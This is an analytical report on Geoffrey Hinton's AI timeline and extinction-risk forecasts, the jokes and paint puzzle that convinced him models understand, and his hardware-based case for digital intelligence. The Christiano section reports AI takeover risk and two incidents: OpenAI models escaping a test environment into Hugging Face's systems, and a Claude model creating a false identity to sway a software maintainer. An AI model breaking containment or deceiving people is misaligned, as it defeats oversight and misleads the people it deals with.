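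### The risk of extinction is a separate number

Hinton has also said that there is a 10% to 20% chance of disaster. This figure is about what AI will do, not when it will arrive, but people confuse it with his arrival forecast because both contain a 10 and a 20. Someone could be certain that AI will overtake people by 2030 and still think the danger is close to zero.

Hinton was reluctant to give a number at first. When CBS asked him about extinction in March 2023, he put the chance only at between 1% and 100%. Two years later he told CBS that the probability of AI taking control was very likely between 1% and 99%, and that nearly all the experts could agree on that. Nolan reports that he then narrowed it to "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess", and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk.

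The April 2025 figure was for a takeover, which might leave people alive, so the chance of extinction by that route can be no higher. Later reports often drop the distinction. For example, Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) gives 10% to 20% as Hinton's figure for AI wiping out humanity after it escapes human control.

In September 2026, Derbyshire asked him about a prediction by others that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone, potentially within a decade. He told her that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but also that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. He was endorsing other people's number and deadline, but the deadline was new to his forecast. If the total risk is 10% to 20% and about 10% falls within the next ten years, at least half of the danger comes before 2036, which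 makes sense only if he expects AI to overtake people by then. If AI has a 50% chance of overtaking people within the decade, a 10% risk of extinction in that period implies a one in five chance of extinction if it does. If the chance of AI overtaking people is 90%, the implied risk is about one in nine.

Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that September that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Hinton more or less concedes this. In the Guardian interview, he says that people wouldn't board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that he gives numbers so they will treat AI as an equally serious risk. That is a fair reason to use a number in a speech, but it also means that the difference between his 10% and his 20% is not informative.

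### Paul Christiano's three years

In the second week of November 2026, several news sites wrongly reported that Hinton had warned of an AI catastrophe within three years. The warning came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

Christiano was the speaker at that year's Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after Hinton, who introduced him on Monday 9 November. Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. Much of his evidence came from recent incidents. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Claude model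 in a British government evaluation had created a false identity to win over a software maintainer.

Hinton responded on the Wednesday. He said he was used to scaring people by telling them that AI would get smarter than them and that it might happen within 10 years. "But I go to Paul's lectures", he went on, and Christiano says it "might happen in the next 18 months. And that's terrifying," Freedom Bunker reports. Hinton said he would tell a group of government leaders this on the Friday and see how they reacted. He was due in Dublin that day as one of two outside guests at the European Union's first leaders' summit on AI.

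Hinton's own figure in that passage was 10 years. He took Christiano's view seriously enough to call it terrifying and to think it worth repeating to heads of government, but he did not say that he shared it. One widely shared post, which Freedom Bunker reproduces, claimed that Christiano had "convinced him that timelines might be as short as 18 months". That goes a little beyond what Hinton said. "Within 10 years" includes 18 months, so he could have given the early dates more weight without changing his forecast. The *Firing Line* range, which the press reported the same week, starts at three years.

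The two men were also talking about different events. Christiano's three-year figure is for a takeover, while Hinton's 10-year figure is for AI getting smarter than people, which Hinton expects to happen first. The 18-month figure is Hinton's summary of what he heard, and "this stuff" in his sentence could refer to either event.

The headlines left all of this out. In the Danish tabloid B.T., the headline of Sanganee's (2026) *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* says the Nobel-winning professor warns that AI *will* kill us in three years, but the article quotes Hinton saying "within 10 years". The Romanian headline of Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* says the "godfather" warns that AI could take control of the world in three years. The article also opens by attributing the warning to Hinton, then quotes Christiano making the forecast. Both articles relay a Telegraph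 report. Linda Ikeji's Blog, a Nigerian site, also attributed the three-year forecast to Hinton, using his nickname, and dated the lectures and the summit a week too late.

Amar Ujala's headline that week also put Hinton's forecast at three years, because its editors had kept only the low end of his range of 3 to 10 years. A reader who saw both stories would have thought that one confirmed the other, but the first had attributed someone else's forecast to Hinton.

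### How large was the revision of 2023?

The size of the change in Hinton's forecast is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence seemed to him, even though he knew the field. The following calculation, which is this report's own and not Hinton's, estimates that strength from the change, mainly to show how badly the method works.

Suppose that each of his ranges is a central 80% interval, with a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives before the range and a 10% chance that it arrives after. Suppose also that his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 5 to 10 years is as large as the step from 10 to 20. This suits forecasts of waiting times, which can't be negative and can run very long.

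Now take one claim, that AI will overtake people within 20 years of 2023, and work out its probability under each forecast.

- Under the tweet's 5 to 20 years, 20 is the far end, so the probability is 90%.
- Under the CBS version of his old view, 20 to 50 years, 20 is the near end, so the probability is 10%.
- Under the Times version, 30 to 50 years, 20 lies well outside the range. The curve has its middle at √(30 × 50), or about 38.7 years, and the range is narrow, so 20 years is about 3.3 standard deviations below the middle. The probability is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

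The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It links the odds before and after someone sees the evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Hinton would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 = 81 to move from 10% to 90%. He would have needed a ratio of about 20,000 if he had started from the Times version.

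| His old view | Chance within 20 years, before | Chance within 20 years, after | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, 20 to 50 years | 10% | 90% (the tweet) | 81 |
| Times, 30 to 50 years | 0.05% | 90% (the tweet) | About 20,000 |
| CBS, 20 to 50 years | 10% | 50% (the 2024 lecture) | 9 |
| Times, 30 to 50 years | 0.05% | 50% (the 2024 lecture) | About 2,200 |

A ratio of 20,000 is absurd here, because it would mean that chatbots as good as those of early 2023 were 20,000 times more probable in a world where AI overtakes people by 2043 than in a world where it doesn't. It is easy to imagine chatbots getting that good and progress then slowing for decades. Even 81 is high for evidence consisting of a few months' experience with new software and an argument about hardware. A ratio of 9 is believable, since it fits someone who found the evidence strong and went from thinking early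 arrival unlikely to thinking it as likely as not.

Hinton changed his mind once, but the ratio ranges from 9 to 20,000 depending on which interview one uses. Small choices about how to read his forecasts have effects nearly as large. The Times figure leaves out "or even longer". If those words stretch the range to 100 years, the old probability rises from 0.05% to about 1.6%, and the ratio for the tweet falls from 20,000 to about 550. If Hinton's ranges were the middle half of his expectations instead of the middle 80%, the ratios for the tweet fall to 9 for the CBS version and about 70 for the Times version. He never said which he meant, and there is no reason to think he had considered it.

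When someone says "30 to 50 years", the listener learns roughly where the middle of the forecast is, but very little about how likely the speaker thinks the event is within 20 years. The calculation depends almost entirely on that probability, which comes from the curve because Hinton didn't give one. Someone who remarks that something is 30 to 50 years off, or longer, isn't offering odds of 2,000 to 1 against its happening within 20. For the same reason, the tweet should not count as a 90% forecast, particularly since Hinton also said in it that he had little confidence in the forecast. The 50% from the Romanes Lecture is the only probability he has attached to a date for AI overtaking people, so an estimate of how far his forecast has moved should start from there.

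## What he saw in the chatbots

Hinton gave two main examples of what had impressed him in the new language models. A Google model could explain why a joke was funny, and GPT-4 had solved a puzzle about painting a house. He concluded that the models understood what they read. How much these examples should have changed his forecast depends on what the models actually did and whether they could have done it without understanding.

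### The jokes

The Google model was PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which had 540 billion weights. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced it for Google on 4 April 2022 in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* and reported scores for many of its abilities. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, PaLM solved 58%, close to the average of 60% for children aged 9 to 12. Narang and Chowdhery gave no score for explaining jokes, but they wrote that PaLM could explain "novel jokes not found on the web" and showed one example.

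In that joke, Google hires an eloquent whale for the team behind its TPUs, the company's own AI chips, and the whale shows the team how to communicate between two pods. PaLM's explanation was that a pod is both a group of these chips and a group of whales. The researchers had first given the model two other jokes with explanations, as examples of the kind of answer they wanted.

The press preferred a different example, which Vice's *Google is teaching AI to explain your jokes to you* and Infobae's *Advances in artificial intelligence* (2022) both reprinted. The question is "What is the difference between a zebra and an umbrella?", and the answer is that a zebra is a striped relative of the horse, while an umbrella keeps you dry. PaLM labeled this an "anti-joke", in which the answer is obvious when the listener expected a funny one.

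Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in the Spectator interview *The godfather of AI*, that PaLM's explanations of jokes "shocked" him. He had concluded that "this might just be a much better form of intelligence". In a later conversation, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said that explaining a joke had always been his criterion for whether the models really understood. His university's news service had already run an interview under a headline about AI needing time to get jokes, so he seems to have chosen the test before seeing the result, which makes it more convincing.

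His accounts differ on which joke it was. In Wired's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer* (2023), he recalls asking PaLM about a joke he had just made up, but he no longer remembers the joke. In Joshua Rothman's New Yorker profile that November, which Scanlan republished with Rothman's annotations, the model is ChatGPT and the joke is Hinton's written reply to an interview request from Fox News: "Fox News is an oxy moron." ChatGPT's first explanation was that he was calling Fox News fake news. Hinton was astonished when, after he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

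There is no conflict here, since he could have tried jokes on both models. But the Fox News example is weaker than Hinton's astonishment suggests. Calling something an oxymoron is an old insult, and ChatGPT's first answer fits it. Only the space made Hinton's version new, and he had to point it out.

At a Toronto event with Fei-Fei Li, Hinton said AI was still terrible at telling jokes, especially at landing a punchline, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

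### The paint puzzle

Hinton described his other example in a talk at EmTech Digital on 3 May 2023. Brown reports that in the same talk he said models like GPT-4 were starting to do commonsense reasoning. Hinton had told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, and that yellow paint fades to white within a year. He asked what he should do if he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

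To check that this works, a solver has to go through several steps:

1. The white rooms are already white, so they can stay as they are.
2. "Fades to white" means that a yellow room becomes white without anyone painting it.
3. Fading takes at most one year and the deadline is in two, so the yellow rooms will be white in time.
4. Nothing will change the blue rooms, so someone has to paint them.
5. Blue rooms painted yellow now will also fade within a year, and so they too will be white by the deadline.

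A solver has to infer that a yellow room can be left alone from the meaning of "fades" and a comparison of two lengths of time. Hinton said that such problems had been very hard for rule-based, symbolic AI for this reason. A programmer would have to supply a rule for fading, another for how colours persist when nothing happens to them, and some way of reasoning about dates. Nobody had programmed any of these into GPT-4. Hinton put its reasoning at the level of a person with an IQ of 80 or 90, and said people were still better at reasoning.

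He admitted that yellow was "not the natural solution". Most people would paint the blue rooms white, which would work immediately. GPT-4's odd answer is better evidence against copying than a sensible one would have been, since hardly anyone can have advised painting a room yellow to make it white. It is also worse evidence of common sense, because GPT-4 combined the facts in the puzzle correctly but missed the easier solution.

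Hinton repeated the test for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that October. Marcus reproduces the transcript, with his own objections, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* This time GPT-4's answer was that the blue rooms needed repainting and the yellow ones did not, and that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The second answer is more sensible than the first, but the test was no longer clean, because by then Hinton had been describing the puzzle in public for five months and OpenAI had updated the model.

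### What he knew from inside Google

Both examples came from systems the public already knew about. The table gives the dates when outsiders could read about each ability and test it themselves.

| Ability | Outsiders could read about it | Outsiders could test it |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM explains jokes | 4 April 2022 | March 2023 for selected developers; May 2023 for the public, with its successor, PaLM 2 |
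| ChatGPT explains jokes | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| GPT-4 solves the paint puzzle | 3 May 2023, when Hinton described it | 14 March 2023, for paying customers |

PaLM's jokes were public knowledge. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes* (2022) covered them three days after the announcement, and in May 2022 Slashdot carried a report on the stage presentation where Google showed PaLM to a general audience.

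For most of a year, working at Google gave Hinton an advantage over outsiders, because he could type his own jokes into PaLM while they could only read the explanations Google had chosen to publish. Companies publish their successes, and a few good explanations are less impressive if the model also produced a hundred bad ones. Someone with access can find out whether it did. But Hinton has never published a list of the jokes he tried or said how often PaLM failed, and he could not remember the one he described to Wired. His access may have justified his confidence, but it gave nobody else any evidence to check.

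PaLM's explanations of jokes seem not to have been enough on their own to change Hinton's mind. They could have done so in April 2022, but he told PBS in May 2023 that he had become convinced of the advantages of digital intelligence only a couple of months earlier. In the conversation excerpted by CEOInterviews, he attributes the change to "a combination of two things", one of which was the jokes. The other was how easily copies of a digital model can pool what they learn, an argument about hardware that he could have made without access to Google.

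### From explaining to understanding

Written out as an argument, his inference from the jokes looks like this:

- Explaining why a joke is funny requires understanding it.
- PaLM explained why jokes were funny.
- Therefore PaLM understood the jokes.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. It is also modest, because most adults can understand a joke about whales. It does not imply Hinton's claim to Lazarus that PaLM was a *better* form of intelligence, or that PaLM would replace anyone.

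PaLM explained some jokes, but Google showed examples without a success rate, so the claim that it could explain jokes in general needed a proper test. Researchers soon ran such tests on other models. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the replies were the same 25 jokes. ChatGPT explained genuine jokes accurately. But unlike a person who understands jokes, it often failed to notice when a supposed joke made no sense, and invented a reason why it was funny.

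*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) tested AI models using the New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest. One task was to pick the caption that belonged to a given cartoon out of five. The best models that worked from the image scored 30 percentage points below people. Another task was to explain the joke, and here the researchers described the cartoon in words so that errors in reading the image would not count against the model. Judges still preferred explanations written by people to GPT-4's in more than two thirds of the comparisons. But GPT-4 won nearly a third of the time against people who had taken care over their answers, and losing such a comparison does not show a failure to understand the cartoon.

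The gap had narrowed on at least one task by 2025. Zhou, Chen, Suresh and colleagues, in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, had models judge which captions New Yorker readers would find funnier. The models reached 82.4% accuracy, up from an earlier best of 67%, and matched human experts. The improvement came partly from training on people's ratings, so the models may have learned what those readers like without learning why.

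The other premise, that explaining a joke requires understanding it, is harder to test. A person who explains a pun correctly has almost always understood it, because nobody memorizes explanations of thousands of puns. A language model might have done something close to that. The PaLM researchers wrote all their test jokes themselves to rule out direct copying, but conceded in a passage quoted by The Next Web that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay and reversed expectations.

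PaLM's explanation of the zebra joke is weak evidence of understanding, because a model without understanding would be nearly as likely to produce it. Many jokes open with "What's the difference between", and plenty of web pages describe flat, literal answers to it as anti-jokes. A model that had merely learned to connect the two would give the same explanation. The whale joke is better evidence. Few people outside Google would have thought of joking about TPU pods, and PaLM had to connect the technical meaning of "pod" with a group of whales, a meaning the joke never spelled out.

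Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Hinton told *60 Minutes* that the models probably lacked much self-awareness and in that sense were not conscious, so by "understands" he means something a model can do without being conscious. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the claims made for neural networks, accepts that the question is partly about definitions. He judges understanding by whether a system can reason flexibly and *reliably* about things it has not encountered before. By that standard, a few impressive answers are weak evidence of understanding, and failures matter as much as successes.

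### Is predicting the next word enough?

The best-known statement of the sceptical view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google over the paper, wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text, according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. On this view, readers supply the meaning, because people can't help looking for a mind behind fluent language.

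Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea a year earlier with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts answering in place of one of them. It does well with small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. It has never seen a stick or a bear, and though it has learned which words follow which, it can't connect any of them with things.

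Hinton agrees that chatbots only predict the next word, but he rejects the conclusion that they don't understand language. He told *60 Minutes* that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences". In the profile that Scanlan republished, he told Rothman that training a system to become really good at prediction forces it to understand, because nothing else will make it good enough. On the New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that "You're just an auto-complete device" is true of people too, because a writer choosing the next word of a sentence draws on more or less everything they have ever learned.

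Hinton also disputed the charge that chatbots copy their training text. He thinks training breaks the text down and builds something new from it, much as an animal breaks its food down into tiny components and builds its own body out of them. It would be misleading to describe that body as made of bits of other animals.

Marcus replied that a program can predict text without understanding it. With a large enough database, it could find the sentence most similar to its input and repeat whatever came next. He wrote that he could do the same in Ancient Greek without understanding the language. He conceded that language models do more than look things up.

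Marcus and Hinton can both be right, because they are talking about different levels of accuracy. Marcus says that looking things up would do "a half decent job" of predicting the next word, and Hinton says that you must be really intelligent to predict it "really accurately". Looking up similar sentences works for common phrases but fails on a sentence unlike any other, such as one about a whale on a chip team. Hinton's argument therefore shows that a *perfect* predictor would have to understand a great deal, but not how much a particular model understands, since every real model predicts imperfectly and might have reached its accuracy by simpler means.

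In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then looked inside the network and found a pattern of activity that tracked which discs lay on which squares. When they altered the pattern to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. Learning to predict moves had led the network to build a model of the board and use it, much as Hinton's argument implies it should. However, language is far more complex than Othello and lacks its exact rules.

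Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later did something similar with a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, "rabbit" was already active internally as a candidate for its last word, and the model wrote the line to lead up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". So a system trained to predict one word at a time can work towards a word several places ahead. This counts against the simplest version of the parrot view, in which the model strings words together with no plan. The experiment doesn't show whether "rabbit" means to the model anything like what it means to someone who has seen one, which was the point of the octopus example.

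Researchers have long been divided over whether language models can understand language. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers by Michael, Holtzman, Parrish and colleagues, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could do so in some meaningful sense, given enough data and computing power.

### Rewording the test

If a model has memorized a puzzle, a small change to the wording should make it fail. Marcus countered Hinton's painted rooms with a variation on a well-known trick question, whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of bricks. (They weigh the same.) Asked about *two* pounds of feathers and one pound of bricks, chatbots in 2023 sometimes answered that the feathers weighed less. Marcus thought that *60 Minutes* had shown a success and ignored the failures. That is a fair complaint, but his own list was also selective, because he had picked out failures.

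Controlled studies avoid this by changing the wording systematically and counting correct answers. Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and colleagues tested another of Marcus's examples in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time when asked questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is. It was right only 33% of the time on the reverse questions, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. A person who knows one of these facts knows both. The failure concerned facts learned in training, though, and models could usually reverse a fact given in the prompt. The paint puzzle is of the second kind, because it supplies every fact needed to solve it.

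In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 of the school arithmetic problems on which Google had tested PaLM, so that they could change the names and numbers. Scores varied between versions that should have been equally difficult. They then added remarks that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small ones from the total, which a child who understood the question would not have done. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points when such remarks were added. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, was much less easily distracted, but its accuracy still fell by 17.5 points.

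Hinton ran into a failure of this kind himself. In a CBS interview in spring 2025, he asked GPT-4 how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer is one, because the brothers' two sisters include Sally, but GPT-4 answered two. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI’s GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) reports that he was surprised it still got this wrong and admitted to trusting the chatbot more than he should. He didn't conclude that the model understood nothing. He usually argues that people also make things up without noticing. He gave Rothman the example of John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, who testified about Watergate conversations before he knew that tapes existed. Dean mixed up who had said what but got the gist right. The comparison fits errors of recall, such as a wrong date, better than the Sally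 error, because the puzzle doesn't depend on memory.

Many of the early failures have since disappeared. In May 2023 Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule behind a pattern of coloured blocks. Most people find them easy. GPT-4, which had to read the patterns as text, solved barely a third in its best category and as few as 3% in another. The researchers had designed the puzzles to be simpler than those in an older test, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the older, harder test. Language models can therefore find abstract rules, whatever the 2023 scores showed about GPT-4.

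Jokes have stayed difficult for models longer than coloured blocks did. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari, Marcuzzo, Albarelli and colleagues, 2025) took puns that models recognized and changed a word in each to remove the pun. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on". With "prolong" in place of "dragon", the sentence has no joke, but models still tended to find one, the same mistake Jentzsch and Kersting had found in ChatGPT two years earlier. On unfamiliar wordplay, the models' success in telling puns from ordinary sentences fell as low as 20%. Hinton's criterion was only whether a model could explain a joke. A model that also explains jokes that aren't there can pass his test partly by recognizing what a joke usually looks like, so a correct explanation is weaker evidence of understanding than he took it to be in 2023.

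## The argument that digital intelligence is the better kind

Hinton's argument that digital intelligence may be the better kind is based on hardware. Explaining jokes and solving puzzles might show that a chatbot understands what it reads, but not that it has an advantage over a brain. Hinton told Lazarus that "for 49 of the 50 years" he had worked on neural networks, he believed brains were better. He changed his mind while trying to build a computer that worked more like a brain.

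### A chip that learns its own quirks

A digital computer stores every number as a string of ones and zeros, and manufacturers design chips so that any two given the same numbers and instructions produce the same result. This precision uses a lot of energy. To multiply a unit's activity by a weight, the chip has to switch many transistors on and off, and a large network does billions of these multiplications for each word it generates.

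An analog chip can do the same multiplication with a single component. A voltage represents the activity, and the component's conductance, which measures how easily it passes current, represents the weight. The current through the component is then the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same wire add up, which sums the products. During his last few years at Google, according to the Rothman profile that Scanlan republished, Hinton worked on chips that would learn by changing their conductances. He told Rothman that "you would go from using a megawatt to thirty watts", which would cut power use by a factor of about 33,000, to roughly what a brain uses.

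The drawback of analog hardware is that its components are never exactly alike, so weights that work well on one chip would work badly on the next. Hinton proposed letting each chip learn weights that suited its own irregularities, though those weights would be useless anywhere else. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, released in December 2022, he called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Digital computation is immortal by comparison, since anyone who has kept the weights can run them on another machine.

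*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* makes the distinction more precise. Chip designers publish an instruction set, a list of the operations a program can use and what each one must do. Programmers write for this list rather than for a particular chip, so their programs run on any machine that implements it. This makes the computation immortal, while a computation without such a standard is mortal.

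Hinton was enthusiastic about mortal computers at the time. In a press report from that winter, *We will see a completely new type of computer*, he said computer scientists "really don't like" the idea because it goes against one of their founding principles, the separation of hardware and software. He thought such computers could be "grown", without the expensive factories that make today's chips.

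### Learning without backpropagation

Backpropagation doesn't suit a chip like this. Tracing an error back through the network requires an exact description of what each component did, which nobody has for a chip full of unknown irregularities. The Forward-Forward procedure avoids the problem by training each layer separately, using only activities that can be measured at that layer.

The network sees real examples and false ones. A real example might be a picture of a handwritten 7 with the label "7" marked on it, and a false one the same picture with the label "4". Each layer computes a score that Hinton calls goodness, the sum of the squares of its units' activities. It then adjusts its weights to push the goodness above a threshold, θ, for real examples and below it for false ones:

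probability that the example is real = σ(sum of squared activities − θ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two units with activities of 1 and 2 have a goodness of 1² + 2² = 5. With a threshold of 3, the layer gives the example a probability of σ(2), or about 88%, of being real. Before passing its activities on, the layer scales them to a standard total size. Otherwise the next layer could read off the goodness and would learn nothing new. To classify a picture, the network tries each label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

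Hinton's results were respectable but not better than backpropagation's. On handwritten digits, a Forward-Forward network got about 1.4% wrong, the same as an equivalent network trained with backpropagation, but it needed about three times as many passes through the training data. On small colour photographs, its error rate was a few percentage points higher. He concluded that the procedure was unlikely to replace backpropagation where power was not a concern. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about brain-inspired methods in general, finding that many suit analog hardware well but do not necessarily compete with backpropagation on digital machines. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which describes a variation on Hinton's procedure, was more hopeful about the energy savings and envisaged systems with trillions of connections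 that run on a few watts.

### How the project changed his mind

To get a machine's power use down to 30 watts, Hinton had to give up the ability to copy what it had learned. Machines with the weights built into their hardware could not pass them on, and each one "would have to go to school", he told Rothman. His December 2022 paper lists the benefits of separating software from hardware, including the ability to train many copies of a model at the same time on a huge dataset, so he knew about this advantage and was willing to give it up for lower energy use.

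Within a few months he thought the trade was bad. In a 2026 podcast excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says, "I suddenly realized they really have this thing that's much better than our brains", meaning that copies can pool what they learn. He told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on StarTalk that this was at the beginning of 2023 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). According to an online collection of his quotations, he traced the change to his research at Google on low-power analog language models.

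Digital hardware had not changed in those months, but Hinton's brain-like learning procedures could not match backpropagation, and language models trained with backpropagation already seemed to know more than any person. He had long disliked the method. In Rothman's profile he called it "so unsatisfying intellectually" but said, "Unfortunately, it just works better." If the brain learns by something like Hinton's procedures, its method may be weaker than backpropagation.

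Hinton's experiments are weak evidence that the brain's learning method is poor. They compared backpropagation with procedures that he and others had invented, and nobody knows whether the brain uses any of them. Hinton told Tyson that researchers still do not know how a brain gets the information it needs to decide whether to strengthen or weaken a connection.

### The argument as he gives it

Hinton set out the whole argument in a public lecture at Cambridge, "Two Paths to Intelligence", on 25 May 2023. The abstract is in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He kept the title for a keynote to language researchers in July, *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), then gave a version at MIT in November as *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) page lists his February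 lecture under the newer title. Jin and Qian report that he used it again in Shanghai in July 2025 (*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks*, 2025).

Put together from the lectures and his interviews, the argument runs as follows:

- Identical digital copies can learn from different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes.
- People have to pass on what they know through language, which is slow.
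- Language models hold far more knowledge than a person in about a hundredth of the connections, which suggests that backpropagation is a better way of learning than the brain's.
- What a digital model has learned survives the loss of its hardware.
- Digital computation is therefore probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

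### Ten thousand copies

At the EmTech Digital conference in May 2023, Hinton asked his audience to imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each looking at a different part of the data. Every copy uses backpropagation to work out how it would like to change each weight. The copies then exchange these proposals, and all of them make the average change. For a single weight *w*, the update is

w ← w − η(1/N)Σgᵢ

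where N is the number of copies, gᵢ is the change in copy *i*'s error per unit change in the weight, and η is the step size. Suppose three copies have a weight of 0.5 and compute slopes of −4, −1 and +2. The average is −1, so with a step size of 0.1 all three move the weight to 0.6. They are still identical and can do the same again with new data.

The average of the slopes equals the slope of the average error, so the copies take exactly the step that one network would take after training on all of their data. This works only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. It would not work between two people's brains, because no connection in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

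To explain why this matters, Hinton compared a doctor who has seen 1,000 patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second doctor would notice patterns that don't show up in a thousand cases, and would have seen even a rare disease many times. He also described the models as "hive minds" in an interview republished by Today in the Markets.

Engineers had relied on this kind of sharing for years. In 2012, Jeff Dean and colleagues at Google described training many copies of one network at once. Hinton's contribution was to treat this standard technique as a reason to rank digital intelligence above biological intelligence.

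The benefit is also smaller than the number of copies suggests. Ten thousand copies that average their proposals take one step together. Random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of items in it, so that step is about 100 times less noisy than a single copy's. Once the step is accurate enough, further copies add little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues, 2018) found that the number of copies needed to reach this point is higher for more complex tasks and rises during training. This supports Hinton's argument, since the hardest problems can make use of the most copies.

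Copies of a model that pool their changes after every training step need very fast connections, but later research has removed this practical obstacle. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston, Dery and colleagues (2025) let copies train separately for many steps before combining the results. The method kept working well as the models grew, so the copies don't have to be in constant contact or even in the same building.

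A more serious limitation is that this sharing happens during training. Hinton said at EmTech that whenever one copy learns anything, all the others know it, but the chatbots he was discussing did not change their weights as they talked to people. They learned nothing from a million conversations until the company used the transcripts in another round of training. When copies of a finished model work together, they usually communicate in words, the slow way humans share knowledge. In the Tyson interview, Hinton praised a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis that works this way, with several copies of a model playing different roles and talking to each other.

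### A hundred bits a sentence

Hinton's usual example of slow teaching is quantum mechanics. He said at EmTech that if he had learned a lot of it and wanted someone else to know it, teaching them would be a long and painful process because he couldn't copy his weights into another brain. The student can only try to produce the same answers as the teacher.

Hinton had developed a version of this for neural networks, called distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. He explained it to Rothman using the example of an art teacher who shows slides and names the painters. A student learns more from hearing that a picture is an odd Titian with a lot of Raphael in it than from hearing only that it is a Titian. Similarly, the large network gives the small one probabilities for the other plausible answers as well as the right one. Two mortal computers could teach each other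 this way, but distillation conveys far less than copying the weights would.

Hinton's figures suggest that digital copies of a model can share far more information at once than people can by speaking. *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, a listener's notes on one of his lectures, gives his figure for speech as about 100 bits per sentence. In the 2026 podcast, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they pool their changes. Conveying a trillion bits in speech would take 10 billion sentences, or about 800 years of nonstop talking at one sentence every two and a half seconds.

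His figure for speech is reasonable. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits per second in all of them, or roughly 100 bits in two and a half seconds. His figure for the copies is, if anything, low, because it assumes one bit per weight and training programs often send 16.

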